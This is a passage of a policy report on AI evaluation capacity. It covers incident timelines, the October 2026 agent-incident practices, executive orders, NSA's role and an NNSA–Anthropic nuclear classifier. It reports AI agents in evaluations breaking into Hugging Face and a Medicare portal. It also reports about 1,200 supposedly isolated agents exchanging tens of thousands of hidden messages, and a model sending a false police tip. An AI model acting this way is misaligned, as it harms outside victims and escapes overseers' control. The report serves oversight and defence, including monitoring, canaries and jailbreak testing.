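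There is a good argument for the capability-based approach, because a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread, and proof that a model is truly new may come too late. But Hoefer also warns that agencies may drift towards it just because it is easier to administer. The June ban fits that worry, since a single demonstration was enough to start it and the comparison with other models came afterwards. The published comparison came from Anthropic. CAISI already compares Chinese and American models, so it has the methods to make such comparisons itself, but it would have to keep them current between crises.

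The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and OpenAI released the model in stages. Transformer reports that CAISI was again only peripherally involved. No American law required OpenAI to wait for approval, but the company had reason to be careful. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.

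### July: agents that attacked outsiders

In April and June, officials worried about what people might do with a model, but in July the problem came from models being tested. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. It then moved to contain them.

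In an investigation published on 26 August, the non-profit METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring system worked. OpenAI and another private group, Redwood Research, published reports the same day.

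Private groups could investigate because OpenAI gave them its records. A government body without the legal power to demand them would also need OpenAI's permission. OpenAI also decided for itself what to change, and in August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training.

AISI soon had a similar problem. In its cyber tests between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). If that rate applied to every run independently, ten runs would carry a 57% chance of at least one incident. Even a small test of this kind therefore needs strong containment. If agents escape, the evaluator has to stop work, find out what happened and warn the people affected, probably with the same specialists it needs for its next test.

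A government can learn of such an event late. OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach of its Medicare portal 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that makes Medicare payments, so an ordinary service agency had to deal with the breach.

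His article describes other long delays. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not detect it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, roughly half of which reached an outside party. The executive himself counts more than 80 incidents. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in a high number, but his figures for the delays come from the developers.

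The intervals in these crises vary enormously:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview (7 April) | Treasury warns the banks (7 April) | Same day |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview (7 April) | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 (2 June) | 56 days |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview (7 April) | CISA gets full access (about 10 June) | About 64 days |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 (9 June) | Commerce Department imposes controls (12 June) | 3 days |
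| Commerce Department imposes controls (12 June) | Commerce Department lifts them (30 June) | 18 days |
| OpenAI's agents start attacking Hugging Face (11 July) | OpenAI traces the attack to them (20 July) | 9 days |
| Medicare portal breach | OpenAI tells the Australian government | 84 days |

The US government could warn banks within hours and ban a model within days, but it took far longer to agree on a policy and to give its own defenders the model. In the incidents involving agents, the slowest step was often discovering or reporting that anything had happened, and more staff at an evaluator would not have shortened that step.

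### The ten incident practices of October

On 16 October NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, issued ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI wrote them with CISA and the NSA's AI security centre, drawing on its experience of testing frontier models securely. The work goes back to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which aimed to include AI in the government's existing incident response methods. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented this aim in *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop on AI incidents on 14 May.

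The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas it or its data may be the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A break-in by an agent can count, as can an unauthorised payment or message to an outsider.

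National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the ten practices, which run from preparation to reporting:

1. Limit what agents can reach. Operators should give them only the access they need, send necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect agents to find mistakes in the setup.
2. Prepare people. This includes drills, a scale for rating severity, outside auditors, and approval from senior leaders before a risky run starts.
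3. Watch for unexpected activity in the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. Operators can also plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it should not.
4. Protect the monitors. Operators should attack their own monitoring systems to test them, and keep agents away from the logs.
5. Preserve evidence, including the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), its logs and the actions it tried without success.
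6. Shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and cancel any passwords or keys they obtained.
7. Restart only after checking that the repaired controls work, for example by replaying the incident against them.
8. Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target.
9. Notify the government. Operators should make all legally required reports, and may voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA.
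10. Share details with the public where appropriate.

These practices apply to organisations that evaluate agents as well as those that train them. A large developer can assign monitoring, handling evidence and contacting victims to separate teams. At an evaluator with a few dozen staff, one person might have to design the test, monitor it and phone the victim. Each precaution therefore takes time from testing, though much less than a serious incident would.

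The reporting rules could have helped most in the Medicare case, but they are voluntary. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the agencies want operators to inform the public "as early as feasible". A developer with an embarrassing incident could use that wording to justify a delay. The practices may still gain some force over time, because courts and insurers could use them to judge whether a company acted reasonably, as the National Law Review article suggests.

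The Mitiga executive mainly objects that the agencies wrote for the laboratories and gave victims little advice. An organisation like Services Australia never ran the agent and cannot see its logs. He recommends that such organisations keep their own records where no agent can alter them. He also criticises the definition of a control incident, which leaves out cases where somebody tricks an agent with hidden instructions. The narrow definition suits investigators who want to know whether a model departed from its task by itself, but the victim suffers the same damage in both cases.

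In November NIST published the findings of the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent with access to many services, and that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because AI systems do not always behave the same way twice. NIST now plans to revise its main guide to incident response and may add one part on attacks on AI systems and another on harm from misuse or malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

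### Four ways to find time

An evaluator can drop planned work. Research, guidelines and standards are the easiest to postpone because no minister is waiting for them that week. If CAISI has 16 people testing models, as in the earlier illustration, a retest that occupies six of them for two weeks takes more than a third of the team's time during that period. The effects of postponing other work appear later. NIST held its workshop two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Guidance issued soon after the workshop might have reached developers before the attack, but the practices came out in October.

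Evaluators can also borrow staff, as CAISI can through the TRAINS Taskforce. Specialists from other agencies can start without a hiring process, and some already have security clearance. But a crisis makes everyone busy at once. In April, the Treasury and the National Cyber Director's office were both dealing with Mythos, and an agency facing the same threat may be reluctant to lend its best hacker.

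Anthropic had many more staff to draw on than CAISI. In the month before it launched Fable 5, it doubled the number of people working on the model's cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. CAISI could not double its testing staff this way without abandoning most of its other duties.

The developer is usually the fastest source of evidence. In June, Anthropic had the models, the computing power and people who understood the safeguards, so it could compare Fable 5 with many other models within two weeks. But a developer chooses which tests to run and which results to present. An evaluator can guard against this by repeating a sample of the tests, as CAISI did with two of Z.ai's published tests of GLM-5.2.

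After the ban, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, assign technical staff to work beside government testers, and provide the testers with "a significant compute allocation". The added staff and computing power would relieve two of CAISI's worst shortages, but CAISI would be testing Anthropic's models with help from Anthropic's employees and on computing power that Anthropic could withdraw. The arrangement would be safer if the two sides set the terms before any dispute and CAISI kept enough staff of its own to check the work.

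Earlier cooperation probably made the June retest possible. Anthropic had already let CAISI and AISI attack several versions of its classifiers, before and after it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers therefore knew how this kind of safeguard worked and had probably kept some of their tools. A team without that experience might have spent the two weeks setting up.

Finally, an evaluator can narrow the question. A team could spend months assessing how dangerous Fable 5 is, but it can find out in days whether a new classifier blocks one known technique. AISI and CAISI saved time this way with Kimi K3. However, officials may mistake the narrow answer for a broad one. A classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time may still miss a technique that nobody has tried.

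A common scale for rating jailbreaks would help officials decide which reports need urgent testing. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same. The companies have an interest in low scores, so the scale would be more useful if CAISI or AISI could check the scores.

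### How a queue forms

Even without a crisis, a team that seems to have enough staff can fall far behind. Suppose, for illustration, that one team tests one model at a time and needs two weeks for each. Models arrive at random, every 2.5 weeks on average. The team is then busy for 2 ÷ 2.5 = 80% of the time. The simplest formula for the average wait before a test begins is:

wait = busy share / (1 − busy share) × test time = 0.8 / 0.2 × 2 weeks = 8 weeks

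This formula assumes that test lengths vary widely, with many short tests and a few very long ones. If every test took exactly two weeks, the average wait would be half as long, or four weeks.

The waits are long because models arrive unevenly. Sometimes three come in a fortnight, then none for two months. The team cannot use idle weeks to test models that do not exist yet, so each cluster creates a backlog that takes a long time to clear. Real releases also cluster. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the Commerce Department banned Fable 5, so CAISI had two urgent models at once.

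With an average wait of four weeks, the 30-day access window under Executive Order 14409 would be almost over before a typical two-week test began. The team would finish 47% of tests within 30 days of a model's arrival in the fixed-length version of the example, but only 35% in the variable version.

When a team is already busy, a little extra work can make waits much longer. CAISI's roughly 40 evaluations date from 2024 onwards, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). That is about one every 2.2 weeks between August 2024 and May 2026. If one team did them all at two weeks each, it would be busy 91% of the time, and a simple queueing formula gives an average wait of 20 weeks. About 10% more work would then be more than the team could keep up with. CAISI's real waits are probably much shorter, because it can run several evaluations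 at once and some are short.

A second team of the same size would cut the average wait from eight weeks to less than three days, and about 84% of tests would finish within 30 days. The improvement is so large because a new model would have to wait only if both teams were busy. Each team would be testing only 40% of the time, which a budget official might consider wasteful. The teams could spend the rest building new tasks and reading transcripts, as long as they could stop when a model arrived.

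Triage is a less expensive way to shorten the wait. If the single team gives half of the models a quick check lasting half a week and the other half a full two-week test, it is busy 50% of the time. The average wait drops to about six days, from four weeks when every model gets a test of exactly two weeks. The quick check may miss the model that most needs a full test, so the team should also give full tests to a few models that pass the check.

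Developers will not wait eight weeks for a voluntary test, so an overloaded evaluator is unlikely to have a visible queue. It will test some models too quickly and others only after release or not at all. An urgent retest like the one in June makes this worse because it is done first and leaves less time for every model after it.

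## How do civilian evaluators work with defence and intelligence agencies?

Civilian evaluators have working relationships with AI developers, while defence and intelligence agencies have secret knowledge and secure places to use it. In the United States, CAISI has chaired a taskforce since late 2024 that brings the two together. But in June 2026, President Trump gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the job of deciding which models have dangerous hacking capabilities. Britain has left testing with AISI, which works closely with the intelligence agency GCHQ.

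### What each side brings

CAISI's main asset is its contact with industry. It has testing agreements with five leading developers, which often give it models with their safeguards off. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton says CAISI offers "technical, scientific and national security expertise" in return (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Other agencies can supply some of the staff and computing power that CAISI lacks.

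A civilian body can also publish what it finds. Hospitals, banks and software companies can act on a public warning, but few employ anyone cleared to read a secret one. CAISI has published less lately. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish version of the Associated Press story.

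Security agencies know more about real attackers than civilian evaluators do. The NSA tracks foreign hacking groups, so it can judge whether a model would give them skills they lack. It also has staff with security clearances and networks that are not connected to the internet.

Evaluators can't simply type a secret question into a model on its developer's servers, because the question would leave a record there. They have three ways around this:

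1. Install the model on a classified network. This allows the most realistic test, but the developer has to trust the government with its most valuable property, and installation takes time.
2. Ask stand-in questions that are about as hard as the secret ones but reveal nothing. This is quick, but someone must first show that success on the stand-ins predicts success on the real questions.
3. Run an unclassified test and have cleared experts mark the transcripts in a secure room. This needs no special installation, but the model never faces the secret question.

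The military's own use of AI may make installation easier. The Pentagon reached agreements with seven companies in spring 2026 to put their models on its classified networks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Those agreements are for everyday use, but an evaluator would still need the newest unreleased version of a model, preferably without its safeguards. Anthropic was also not among the seven companies.

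### The TRAINS Taskforce

In November 2024 the centre, then still called the AI Safety Institute, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists these founding members besides the institute:

- the Defense Department, including NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
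- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency
- the National Institutes of Health.

Members were to develop tests together, assess risks and try to make models misbehave. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities and hacking.

NIST announced no separate budget for the taskforce. Each member was to lend its own experts and equipment. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, chose an applied research psychologist and the leader of its generative AI investment (PNNL, 2024).

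The taskforce continued after the change of president and had grown to include more than ten agencies by May 2026. NIST does not say how many of CAISI's evaluations the taskforce's members have joined or what changed as a result. The taskforce does not appear to have published a report of its own, so outsiders cannot judge its work.

### NSA's AI Security Center

In September 2023, the NSA announced its AI Security Center to help protect the AI systems of the government and its defence contractors. The centre's early public work was advice, including an April 2024 guide to deploying AI systems securely, which it issued with American and allied cyber agencies.

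President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI added testing to the duties of NSA's centre. It gave the centre 120 days to build the ability to run rapid classified tests of whether models could help with cyber-attacks, and required it to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute. The institute was to deal with developers and seek to test at least two frontier models before their release.

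NSA does not appear to have published any results from such tests. The best public evidence that the two centres can work together is the guidance on incidents involving AI agents that they wrote with CISA in October 2026. Members of a NIST consortium commented on it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. By then NSA had renamed its centre the Super Intelligence Security Center. Developers can report incidents to both centres, as The Vanguard USA notes, so neither centre has to wait for the other to share the reports.

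### What DARPA's research adds

The AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA lead a research programme with CAISI, but neither body appears to have published results from one. Several of DARPA's own projects, however, bear on evaluation:

- GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) produced free software for testing how well a model withstands inputs designed to fool it.
- AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, where ordinary evaluators have to generalise from a sample of tasks.
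- SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a team that attacks military AI systems as an enemy would.
- The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, was a competition to build systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. Besides flaws that the organisers had planted, the finalists found 18 real ones, and each task cost about $152 on average.

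CAISI can benefit most easily by downloading the software that these projects release publicly. TRAINS offers only an indirect route, since its named founding members did not include DARPA. They did include the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which took over GARD's tools in 2024. DARPA's programmes also tend to last for years, so they can give CAISI better methods but can't produce results in time for a model due for release next month.

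NIST has worked more directly with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2019, looked for ways to detect hidden backdoors in AI models. NIST prepared many models, some with backdoors, and ran researchers' detection software on models the researchers had never seen. The intelligence agency chose the problem and the civilian agency tested the solutions, which is a sensible way to divide a project. CAISI is a different part of NIST from the one that did this work, but the work is directly relevant to CAISI's task of finding backdoors in foreign systems.

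### Executive Order 14409

Trump changed the division of labour on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to design a new system for testing the cyber skills of advanced models. It has five steps:

1. The agencies build classified benchmarks and set a threshold. A model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model".
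2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
3. The director of NSA decides.
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets.
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The aim is to give defenders, particularly operators of critical infrastructure, time to fix their systems.

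The order does not name CAISI. The agencies must consult NIST's director about the benchmarks and the voluntary scheme, but the order does not require the NSA director to consult NIST before making a determination. The NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and representatives of the Department of War (the administration's other name for the Defense Department). The agencies can still involve CAISI, because the order directs them to coordinate with others "as appropriate".

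| | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with developers | AI Safety Institute | Treasury, NSA and CISA, in addition to CAISI's existing agreements |
| Cyber tests | Institute, with classified tests by NSA | Classified benchmarks, with the decision left to NSA's director |
| Nuclear, chemical and biological tests | Several agencies, including the institute | Not covered |
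| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

A good reason to involve NSA is that a benchmark that includes real, unpublished attack methods would itself be useful to hackers. But a developer that disagrees with the result may be unable to see the test, and the agencies need only share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

The section rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models, so a developer can ignore the process. The June suspension of Anthropic's models may have made ignoring it look riskier.

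The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer three and still comply. The order counts them back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release, though CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes them as the days before a model's release. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wants longer access and clear expectations of how developers will act on findings before they release a model more widely.

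A larger gap, according to the same response, is that developers often use their best models internally long before releasing them, and never release some at all. Such a model may never reach the 30-day stage, because no trusted partner is waiting for it. Joe O'Brien, a co-author, wants NSA to include internal models in its benchmarking whether or not developers plan to release them. Bearman would extend the threshold to chemical, biological and nuclear risks and to models that can speed up AI research. CAISI already tests for some of these risks under its own agreements.

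The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmarks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract hackers.

### The undisclosed framework

The agencies finished the voluntary scheme by their deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the scheme contained, who had seen it, or when companies would use it. Officials discussed the scheme with companies in a closed meeting on 4 August.

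One detail that emerged from the meeting is that the scheme will not cover open-weight models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption.

The exemption changes little for Chinese models, because a company like Moonshot was unlikely to offer NSA a month's early access and any agency can download its models once they are out. It matters more for American open-weight models, because testing before release is most useful when the weights will be public. A developer can restrict a closed model if someone finds a danger after release, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Most of the public evidence about open-weight models will have to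 come from bodies like CAISI and AISI, as it did for Kimi K3.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has defended a "flexible" scheme by arguing that regulation would be out of date within 48 hours. This is a reasonable argument against writing a technical threshold into law, but a weaker one for keeping the scheme secret, because officials could revise a published voluntary scheme at any time. They have a better case for keeping the threshold and the test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to stay just below the threshold. They could still publish the procedure, the time limits and the rules for choosing partners.

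### NSA as tester and customer

Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in defence and intelligence. Its 15 addressees include the secretaries of defence, energy and the Treasury, but not the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees CAISI. The memorandum replaced Biden's, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

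The memorandum directs agencies, including NSA, to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. It also gives NSA's AI Security Center a role in working with industry to secure data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing.

NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August that the agency was talking to developers about "access to all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). According to ExecutiveGov, such access might involve using a service that the developer hosts, running the model in a government-controlled environment, or using it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether NSA had received any unreleased model, or whether the voluntary scheme was fully in operation.

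An agency that uses a model every day will learn things that a short test would miss. But NSA also breaks into foreign computer networks, and a model that finds unknown software flaws can help it do that. The agency could be tempted to keep a flaw for its own use when the public would be safer if the software's maker fixed it. NSA once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. Somebody stole the tool and published it in April 2017, and a month later attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

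The order addresses this problem with a clearing house, led by the Treasury with NSA and CISA, to find software flaws and coordinate their repair. Giving the lead to another department is a useful safeguard, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearing house in the 2027 budget.

NSA's access to models also depends on politics. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency lost access to the model in June. NSPM-11 adds to this risk because, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, it directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy. A contract dispute could leave the government's main evaluator of cyber risk without one of the models it most needs to examine. CAISI's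 separate agreements with developers are valuable partly for this reason.

### The case for an outside assessor

The order is somewhat unclear about what NSA's director decides. It directs the agencies to set a threshold for covered models, then states that the director shall make "such a determination". This could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model meets it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy takes it to mean the decision about a particular model.

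The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, assumes the director has the power both to set the standard and to check models against it. Liu objects that whoever sets a standard should not be the only one to check whether a model meets it, because nobody else with the right expertise would catch a mistake. Treasury and CISA help set the standard, but they are unlikely to overrule NSA on a technical question about hacking.

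Mistakes are likely even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a model is covered if it completes a simulated attack in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would meet that threshold 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would miss it 17% of the time. With 50 attempts and a threshold of 25, the model with the 40% rate would meet it about 10% of the time. An outside assessor could notice that ten attempts were too few, or that the computing budget was too small, without knowing anything about the model.

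Liu proposes that the Defense Department use Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs) as assessors. These are non-profits that work under long-term contract to a government agency. Her four candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess.

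Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the programme in which the government approves cloud services after an outside assessor examines them. Her version avoids a weakness of FedRAMP, which is that the cloud company usually pays its own assessor.

Adding an assessor could cause delays, and the government has at most 30 days with a model. Liu accepts that an assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and secure facilities. Repeating every test could use up much of the 30 days, but examining the benchmarks and the threshold in advance, then rechecking a small sample of results, would use little of the time available for each model.

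Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because each extra organisation that holds the benchmarks is another place they could leak from. These centres already handle secret work, so the added risk is probably acceptable for one of them, but it would be harder to justify for all four.

Defenders of the present arrangement could also argue that NSA already has the necessary expertise, and that outsiders would know less about hacking than the people they were checking. Liu's candidates do have experience of AI and cybersecurity, but much of it comes from working for the agencies that the order puts in charge, which weakens their independence. NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so that centre would be a poor choice to check NSA. Carnegie Mellon's institute looks better suited, because its sponsor is the Defense Department and it has helped researchers and companies disclose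 software flaws since the late 1980s. Even so, a centre that depends on defence contracts may hesitate to embarrass NSA, which is part of the department.

CAISI could do some of this checking itself. It has tested many of the models, has the statistical expertise, and conducts no hacking operations. It would need more staff with security clearances, a formal right to see NSA's benchmarks, and the willingness to contradict a far larger agency.

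Liu also wants NIST, in consultation with NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions an organisation performs. No such criteria exist at present. A bank or power company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can repair its systems first, so the competitors will want to know why they were left out. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the classified tests and is the easiest part of her proposal to adopt.

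### AISI and British intelligence

Britain gave intelligence officials a place in this work from the beginning. When ministers announced an advisory board for AISI's predecessor in September 2023, its members included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, and the deputy national security adviser. AISI has since worked with several parts of the security system:

- GCHQ had employed AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, as its chief AI officer.
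- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, gives public advice and helps with serious incidents. In 2025 it and AISI jointly explained how developers could reward outsiders who report ways around a model's safeguards.
- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the Ministry of Defence's research agency. Its site at Porton Down specialises in defence against chemical and biological weapons, so its scientists can judge answers that AISI's computer scientists can't.
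- The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a partnership of government bodies, including GCHQ, Dstl and AISI, with universities and the Alan Turing Institute. It studies how attackers could exploit AI systems and how to protect them.

LASR started in November 2024 with £8.22 million of government money, or about $11 million at the exchange rate used earlier. That is slightly more than Congress gives CAISI in a year, although the British sum was not annual.

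Britain has no equivalent of the covered frontier model, so the NCSC did not have to approve a formal designation before AISI published its results for Mythos Preview in April 2026. No British intelligence chief has a published power to decide which models count as dangerous.

Because this relationship is informal, AISI depends on good relations between a few officials, some of whom have recently changed jobs, and the public can't see how much GCHQ influences its choice of tests. The move to the Cabinet Office may strengthen the connection, since that department also includes the staff who support the National Security Council.

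GCHQ has the same conflict of interest as NSA, because it both hacks foreign networks and defends British ones. Britain reduces the problem by leaving testing and dealings with developers to a civilian body. France goes further by separating attack from defence. Its cyber agency ANSSI, a member of the French evaluation network INESIA, protects networks, while a different service collects foreign intelligence. A developer that shows ANSSI a flaw therefore has less reason to fear that the agency will want to keep it secret.

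## What do national laboratories contribute?

The US government's knowledge of nuclear weapons is mostly in the Energy Department and its 17 national laboratories, which also have biologists, chemists and some of the world's fastest computers. The June 2026 order that put NSA in charge of cyber tests does not cover nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In 2024 the Energy and Commerce Departments agreed how the laboratories and CAISI's predecessor would divide the work of testing AI for risks from these weapons. Most of the laboratories' newer agreements with AI developers are about using AI for science.

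### Secrets, wet laboratories and computers

American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, and only people with a special clearance may see it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, oversees the three laboratories that design and engineer them: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. A CAISI employee without that clearance can't check a model's answers about bomb design. Wendin Smith, then a senior NNSA official, said the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for such evaluations, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

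In biology, much of the scarce knowledge is practical rather than secret. A beginner can follow a correct written procedure and still fail because the cells die. The most direct way to test whether a model helps is to watch people work in a wet laboratory, where they handle cells and chemicals. One group gets the model, another gets only the internet, and both attempt a harmless procedure that needs the same skills as a dangerous one.

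Studies of whether a model helps beginners do laboratory work need many participants. If 20% of beginners succeed without the model and 40% with it, a study needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each of the 160 participants spends two weeks at the bench, the study takes more than six person-years, not counting supervisors' time. A team of 16 testers could not run it alone, but a laboratory with benches, safety officers and trained supervisors could.

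Los Alamos has worked with OpenAI to evaluate how scientists can safely do laboratory work with models that handle images as well as text. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the aim as getting beyond text-only tests. Scientists at the national laboratories could also improve cheaper tests by checking whether models' answers are correct, which CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 did not do.

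The laboratories could also contribute computing power. Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*, puts the combined power of the Energy Department's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaFLOPs (4 billion trillion calculations a second, at the low precision that AI can use). These supercomputers draw about 230 megawatts, and the 230 chips that CAISI could rent with its loan would draw about 0.15% of that, assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip with cooling. A tiny share of the laboratories' machines would therefore make a big difference to CAISI, if it could get time on them when a model arrived.

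Livermore has also worked with the department's cybersecurity office to build the Mjölnir AI Testbed, a testing service for the energy industry. Power companies and their suppliers upload a model, attack it, and see how easily it leaks information or can be manipulated, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. Because every model faces the same attacks, users can compare the results. But a company can upload only a model it has a copy of, which normally rules out the leading closed models.

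### Testing nuclear risk without giving away the answers

An evaluator who finds that a model knows a nuclear secret has an awkward problem. The developer needs to know what went wrong, but telling its engineers which answer was correct would reveal the secret. NNSA and Anthropic found a partial solution in a project that began in April 2024. Anthropic describes how it worked:

1. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment to see what nuclear information they could extract.
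2. NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", which distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of classification that Anthropic's staff could see.
3. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.
4. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts from examples that NNSA supplied, and ran the classifier on them.
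5. NNSA checked the classifier's labels. Anthropic made changes, and the two repeated the cycle.

NNSA had to reveal which kinds of questions worried it, but not the answers. Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic also did not have to hand over its customers' conversations.

In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These three figures also reveal the mix of prompts. If *p* is the share that were worrying, then:

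1 − *p* × (1 − 0.948) = 0.962, so *p* = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If the total is taken as 300, about 80 were harmless. That is too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

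A 1% false-positive rate would matter a lot in real use. If people had a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 dangerous ones, the classifier would flag about 95 dangerous conversations and 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

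The percentages measure how well the classifier works, not what weapons information Claude could provide. NNSA does not appear to have published what it learned in its year of attacks, so the public can't tell whether Claude ever produced anything a weapons designer would find alarming. The classifier may also miss dangers that were too secret to put on the list. It protects only models that the developer runs itself, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier.

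Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Those developers could copy the method but would still need NNSA to check their labels.

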